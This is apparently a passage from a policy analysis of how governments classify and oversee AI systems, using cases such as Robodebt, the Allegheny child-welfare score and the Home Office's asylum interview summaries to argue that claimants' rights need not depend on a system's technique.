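| Glass-box | Can see which factors raised a score | Can read the weight of each factor | Can dispute the data or the use of a factor |
| Black-box | Sees a score, perhaps with an approximate explanation | Can change the inputs and compare results | Can dispute the data and the result, but hardly the reasoning |
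| General-purpose | Sees a text whose stated reasons may not have produced it | Can test instructions and outputs, but rarely the supplier's training data | Can dispute the text if she receives it |
| Agentic | Sees results and perhaps a log of steps | Can examine the log and watch the system at work | Can dispute a step if the office recorded it and tells her |

A hand-coded rule can be as hard for a claimant to understand as a neural network if the office keeps its code secret.

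Readable rules can still be wrong or unfair. American benefit systems such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS failed mainly because people had coded policies wrongly. Even a correctly coded rule can discriminate. A rule that refuses everyone who has been unemployed for more than six months may exclude women who took maternity leave, although it doesn't mention sex. An auditor therefore has to check who gets refused as well as read the code.

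The child-welfare score in Allegheny County is a glass-box system because it uses logistic regression, which gives each factor a weight that an expert can read. But reading the weights wouldn't have revealed the fault that fed incorrect zeros into the live system. Simple models may also fit small groups badly even when they fit most people well, which gives authorities a reason to try more complex ones.

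Amazon's abandoned software for sorting job applications was a black-box system. It learned from ten years of CVs and marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges or sports. Amazon couldn't fix this by deleting a line of code, because the bias came from a combination of many weak signals.

General-purpose systems are black-box systems trained for broad use, usually by an outside company. An authority can adopt one without its own data or engineers, but it may then rely on the supplier's general test results instead of testing the system on its own work. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly suggested to business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Although the chatbot made no decisions, an employer who followed its advice could have broken the law.

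An agentic system takes several steps towards a goal. In the housing office, it might search the population register, write to the son's former landlord and suspend the payment. A check of the final result would come too late to stop the letter, so somebody has to monitor the system while it works.

The typology treats agentic systems as a subset of general-purpose ones. This is slightly too simple, because the typology also counts self-driving vehicles as agentic, and developers can build those for driving alone. Simple code can also act on the world, as Robodebt did when it sent debt letters. An authority should therefore ask separately what a system can do without approval and whether anyone can inspect how it works.

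### What researchers leave out

The typology comes with a review of 91 highly cited papers on AI in government, published between 2019 and 2025. It looks for three kinds of imprecision:

- **Underspecification:** 50 papers, or 55%, gave too little information to identify the class of system they studied.
- **Mischaracterisation:** 31% justified their research with one kind of system and then studied another. A paper might open with the dangers of opaque risk scores, for example, and then examine a rule-based benefits calculator.
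- **Overgeneralisation:** 41% drew at least one conclusion that was broader than their evidence supported.

Nineteen papers clearly studied black-box systems and eleven studied general-purpose ones. None studied an agentic system.

These rates depend partly on a strict rule that flagged a paper for a single faulty claim. A second researcher checked the 148 flags and removed 20. She could not add any, so the review may have missed some problems. But she also knew that a colleague had already found fault with the passage, and the review did not measure how often two researchers working independently would have agreed.

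A broad conclusion about different kinds of system may still be true. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people followed an algorithm's prediction no more often than an expert's. That result may not apply to a language model that argues for its recommendation, because the argument might persuade officials more than a bare score does. It would take another experiment to find out.

### A refusal is a refusal

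A refusal of housing benefit has the same legal force whether a spreadsheet or a neural network produced it, and the claimant still has to pay the rent. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so a law that applied only to sophisticated AI would not have helped the people pursued for debts. The EU's AI Act has this gap because it excludes hand-coded rules.

Duties that depend on a system's technique also become outdated quickly. Ten years ago, a government chatbot usually followed a script, but one with the same chat window may now run on a language model. If people had a right to reasons only when an authority used one of the two, the authority could add or remove that right by changing its software, and might even choose worse software to avoid giving reasons.

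This is a strong argument about who should have rights, but the kind of system still affects whether people can use them. Because Robodebt's method was readable, government lawyers could see before the scheme began that it conflicted with the law, though their warning didn't stop it. If a black-box model had calculated the debts, lawyers would have needed to test it on many cases to find the error, and engineers couldn't have corrected it by changing one formula.

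A legislature could therefore give everyone the same right to reasons and an appeal but require different evidence for different systems. The office could produce the rule and the facts for a coded rule, but would also need test results for a black-box score.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The British Home Office uses two language-model tools in asylum cases. One summarises interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The other finds and summarises official information about the countries people have fled. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing that calls for both tools to be suspended, reports that they run on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024.

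Neither tool recommends granting or refusing asylum. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) maintains that they "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". On Røhl's scale, the interview tool belongs to type B, in which software collects and presents data. But type B software that retrieves a wage record shows the official the record itself, while the interview tool writes a new text, and the official can't tell from that text what is missing.

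Suppose a woman seeking asylum says on page 38 of her interview transcript that police came to her brother's house looking for her after she fled. A software-generated summary covers her arrest and escape but omits the visit. Because of that omission, an official who reads only the summary may conclude that the police have lost interest in her and refuse asylum, even though the software made no recommendation.

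In Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), barristers point out that officials must consider all the material facts, some of which a summary may leave out. They think the Home Office probably acts unlawfully by not telling applicants about the AI tools or showing them the output. This is a legal opinion commissioned by a campaign group, not a court ruling.

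The Home Office argues in its defence that officials don't rely on the summary alone. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) says they must read all the evidence before deciding, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. Alsherif and Deen object that officials needn't verify the summary against the original. Both statements can be true, since an official can read a transcript without checking the summary against it line by line. If the official reads page 38, she can learn about the police visit without noticing that the summary left it out.

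The pilot doesn't show whether officials will do this. Officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. A summary can legitimately save time by reminding an official of a case or helping her find her way around a long transcript. It can also save time because she skips pages, and the published results don't distinguish between the two.

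A check of some of the pilot's decisions found similar quality with and without the tool, but specialists had reviewed every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about what happens when an official receives a bad summary. When asked in Parliament how the Home Office would keep faulty summaries from caseworkers once the tool was in use, Norris mentioned quality checks on interviews and decisions and a system for reporting errors, but no advance screening. The tool had become operational on 27 April 2026, the day before his answer.

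The pilot was also small. In its first phase, 60 officials used the tool and 15 did not, and only 26 users answered the survey. Of the users, 23% weren't fully confident in the summaries, which would be about six people if the figure comes from that survey. To keep the pilot simple, the designers left out references showing where in the transcript each fact in a summary came from, so an official who doubts a sentence has to search the whole interview.

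Time pressure makes this more worrying. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, found that about 84% of the decision-makers surveyed thought senior managers put quantity before quality. Decision-makers typically left the job after about 11 months. The inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions met the Home Office's quality standard in the year to October 2025, while the Home Office's own figure was 62%. The target was 75%.

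Those results predate the summary tool, so they aren't evidence against it. They may even support using it, since officials working without it overlooked important facts. Inspectors also found that some interviewers asked applicants to limit their answers, and a summary can't include what an applicant never got to say. But an inexperienced official with a target to meet has good reason to read no further than the summary.

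Existing tests of influence don't work well for summaries. In the SCHUFA case, the court could ask how often banks refused people with low scores, but a summary gives officials no score to follow or override. The Home Office would need specialists to mark the material facts in a sample of transcripts, then check which facts are missing from the summaries and whether officials' decisions still take them into account. It should compare the results with decisions made without the tool, because officials also miss facts on their own.

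The kind of system also affects what the Home Office should disclose. A hand-coded tool that copied names, dates and places from fixed fields would omit things too, but anyone could read the list of fields. A language model's instructions partly determine what it includes, and Open Rights Group points out that small changes to them can produce very different results. The Home Office has refused to publish the instructions. A newer model might omit less, but an auditor would still need the instructions, the model version and the original transcripts to check.

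### One chatbot, several roles

A fraud model can only produce fraud scores, but the same general-purpose chatbot can summarise a file or draft a refusal. An authority therefore can't tell the chatbot's role from the software alone.

British immigration judges are approved to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, it can prepare case outlines, summarise evidence and list disputed issues for a decision template. Judges may not use it for analysis, but they may ask it whether a draft decision deals with all the evidence. This check could catch omissions caused by a careless summary, but it comes close to analysis because Copilot must make some assessment of what is relevant to identify a gap.

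EUAA, the EU's asylum agency, describes a Norwegian pilot in which the system has a narrower role. The plan is for up to 20 experienced case officers at the immigration appeals board to use Copilot Chat for selected tasks, such as writing the background section of a draft decision, and to handle the rest of the case as usual.

Approval doesn't control everything staff do. EIN, a British immigration-law information service, reports that an academic who reviewed the Home Office's country information on Colombia found source links that had passed through ChatGPT. Officials may use a note on country conditions in many claims, though it doesn't decide any of them. *Großbritannien*, in the Austrian weekly ZurZeit, quotes Tuckett as saying that inspectors found signs of improper use of Copilot and ChatGPT in asylum interviews and decision letters. The article is a poor guide to the scale of the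 problem, because elsewhere it applies the result of a 47-case check to some 34,500 grants of asylum.

When an authority calls such a tool "decision support", it describes only the use it approved. To know the tool's actual role, the authority needs records of what staff ask it to do and where its answers end up.

### Plans, prototypes and a virtual minister

Many of the more ambitious systems are still plans or tests. Every council in England can use Extract, which turns old planning documents and maps into data. But a second tool, which gives planning officers an initial assessment of householder applications such as loft conversions, is described in Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England’s planning system* as an early prototype on trial in three councils, with a national launch by 2027 if it succeeds. An officer must review and approve each assessment,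 so the tool's announced role is to support decisions.

The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* likewise announces pilots of software that summarises digital evidence for the police, with wider use planned for 2027. Ministers promise that it will save thousands of hours, but this is a forecast. As in asylum cases, much will depend on whether investigators open the original files when the summary makes them look irrelevant.

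Neither tool, as described, is agentic. *A Technical Typology* calls agentic systems in government "still in their infancy" and gives Estonia's Bürokratt as its example. Bürokratt began as a hand-coded chatbot, and Estonia is adding a language model that can query public databases to answer complex questions. In the long term, it is supposed to coordinate the agents of different government bodies. A system that looks up a person's records to answer her question does more than a scripted chatbot, but is far from deciding her benefits.

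In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, the virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, as a minister who would handle public tenders and keep them free of corruption. The announcement suggested that software would replace officials, but a presidential decree that month made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister.

Diella's title of minister doesn't show what the software does in a tender. It supports the decision if it checks whether each bid includes the required certificates, but replaces it if it picks the winner. A firm that loses a contract needs to know which it did, and whether a fixed formula or a language model ranked the bids. The firm also needs a person or office it can take to court, and the title doesn't provide one.

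### Which distinctions still work

The line between supporting and replacing a decision is still useful for deciding when someone should have a right to human review. It is a weaker measure of influence, because a system can shape a decision by choosing the facts before anyone recommends an outcome. The four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished describe that influence better than a single label. The asylum tool, for example, automates part of the information analysis, while the official still selects the outcome.

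The distinction between coded and learned rules is also valid, but it is too coarse for an auditor. The Allegheny score and a language model are both learned from data, but only the Allegheny score has weights that an auditor can read. Whether a system is narrow or general-purpose also matters, because a general-purpose system can change roles without any change to the software, and the public authority often depends on an outside supplier to explain or correct it.

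The meaning of "in the loop" is clear when an official must approve a single decision. An agent takes several steps, so the authority has to specify which ones need approval. It might let the housing agent search the register freely but require an official's consent before the agent contacts a landlord or stops a payment. If the official gave only one approval at the end, she would be responsible for steps she had no chance to prevent.

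The distinction between "AI" and other systems is the least useful one for the person affected. The woman in the asylum example needs the summary the official read and the transcript, so that she can point to page 38, but she doesn't need to know how a neural network works.
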